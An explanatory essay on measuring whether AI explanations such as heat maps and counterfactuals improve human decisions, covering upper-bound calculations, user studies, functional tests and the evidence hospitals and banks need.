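Nobody relying on these scans could average better than 0.6, with or without a heat map. Suppose doctors working with the AI's answer biopsied 40 patients in the first group and 10 in the second, choosing at random within each. They would average 0.54, so an explanation could add at most 0.06. A map that raised their average to 0.56 would achieve a third of the possible gain.

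If the disease rates in the two groups were 45% and 35%, the best decision would be to do no biopsies in either group, for an average of 0.5. An explanation that made the difference between the groups perfectly clear would then be no more useful than an instruction not to do biopsies. Researchers could discover this from existing records and choose a better task.

Guo and colleagues ran the same calculation on real hospital records and chest X-rays. They estimated that decisions could score 0.12 higher than those made without any information about the patient, an improvement of about a quarter. They also looked back at an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained, and their measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. The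 researchers say their method would have predicted this, but they did the calculation after the results were known.

The upper limit is less certain than the example suggests. Every X-ray is different, so a program that learned from each one separately could memorise the diagnoses and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images, but they acknowledge that the limit then applies only to people who see the grouped information. A radiologist might beat it by looking at the original scan, or by examining the patient and learning something that isn't in the AI's inputs. The method can partly correct for this by checking whether doctors' past decisions contain useful information missing from those inputs.

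The proof also applies better to someone deciding about a patient than to someone investigating the model. Two models can give the same answer for the same scan but have different internal activity, so even an ideal auditor can learn something new from an explanation based on that activity. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the task was to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. Three SAE features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner would need, but they improved the judgements by only 2 percentage points, and five features improved them by 4. The judge was another language model, used in place of a person, so the gap may be different for people.

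### Objections to testing explanations on people

User studies are expensive, and each result applies to a particular AI, display and group of users. Sokol and Vogt think this is one reason the results conflict. They propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately. Researchers would use computed tests to check whether the algorithm produces accurate information about the model, and experiments with people to check whether a display, such as a heat map or a sentence, communicates information well. They would then test the assembled system in its intended setting. Over time they could build a library of tested parts, so that a new tool wouldn't need testing from the beginning.

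Testing the parts separately would help to locate failures. If radiologists ignore a faithful map, the developer needs to improve the display rather than the algorithm. But Sokol and Vogt are too optimistic about how much testing their approach could save. They suggest that counterfactual explanations need only computed tests because researchers have already tested them thoroughly on people. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, however, people often misread faithful counterfactuals. Parts that work separately may also fail together, for instance if an accurate map and a clear display take too long to read during a busy shift. Sokol and Vogt's final test of the whole system is therefore essential.

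Functional evaluation takes far less time and money, because a computer can score thousands of explanations overnight. It is a good way to reject bad tools before testing them with people. For example, if a map looks the same after its model's weights have been randomised, developers can reject it without recruiting 88 radiologists. But, as Doshi-Velez and Kim argued, developers should validate a score in experiments with people before relying on it.

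Testing whether a score predicts human performance requires more than a few tools. If researchers compare three, a worthless score has a one in six chance of ranking them in the same order as human performance. With five tools, the chance falls to one in 120. Researchers can also vary the accuracy of a single explanation and keep everything else the same, as Baer and colleagues did. Once researchers have found a score that predicts performance for one kind of user and task, developers could use it to choose between later versions of a tool without a full experiment each time.

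According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, however, publishing culture in computer science discourages large studies of existing methods, especially studies in which the methods fail.

Some people object that better decisions are not the only reason to explain. One commenter on Hullman's post argued that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use an AI that can't be questioned, however accurate it is. Explanations might then help by persuading doctors to use it. Another commenter imagined an AI that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If she learned that the reason was the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol anyway in protest. Her decision would be worse by the AI's measure, but the explanation would have let her act on her own values. Hullman agreed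 that an account of explanations should cover cases where the chosen score leaves out something people care about.

These are good reasons to test something else, but a test is still needed. The first commenter's argument works only if the explanations let doctors review the AI's reasoning properly, and a placebo explanation might persuade them just as well. If a refusal notice is supposed to help people correct their records, researchers could give volunteers loan files with planted clerical errors and count how many errors they find with and without the notice.

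### How much evidence to ask for

The evidence an organisation needs depends on how much harm a misleading explanation could do and how easily someone would notice. If a film service wrongly says it recommended a film "because you watched westerns", the viewer might waste an evening. The service should check that the statement is true of its model, and could then run a small study to find out whether people like the feature. A developer looking for faults can also use an explanation tool with weak evidence behind it if each suspected fault is quick to check.

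A hospital that gives explanations as a reason to trust an AI's diagnoses needs much more evidence. The explanation method should have passed a faithfulness check on models with known rules. A preregistered experiment with the kind of doctors who will use the tool should have shown that the explanations help more than the AI's answer alone and more than a placebo. The experiment should have included enough wrong AI answers to measure overreliance. Another team should have repeated the result elsewhere, and the hospital should keep measuring errors after it starts using the tool. A bank that uses explanations to review loan refusals needs similar evidence from its own staff, because neither staff nor applicants can easily tell when an explanation is wrong.

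Some organisations won't be able to run such studies, particularly in specialties with only a few dozen doctors. They can still use an AI that has done well in performance tests, and they can show its explanations to staff who find them helpful, as long as there is no sign that the explanations increase errors. But they shouldn't count those explanations as a safeguard or reduce other checks because of them.
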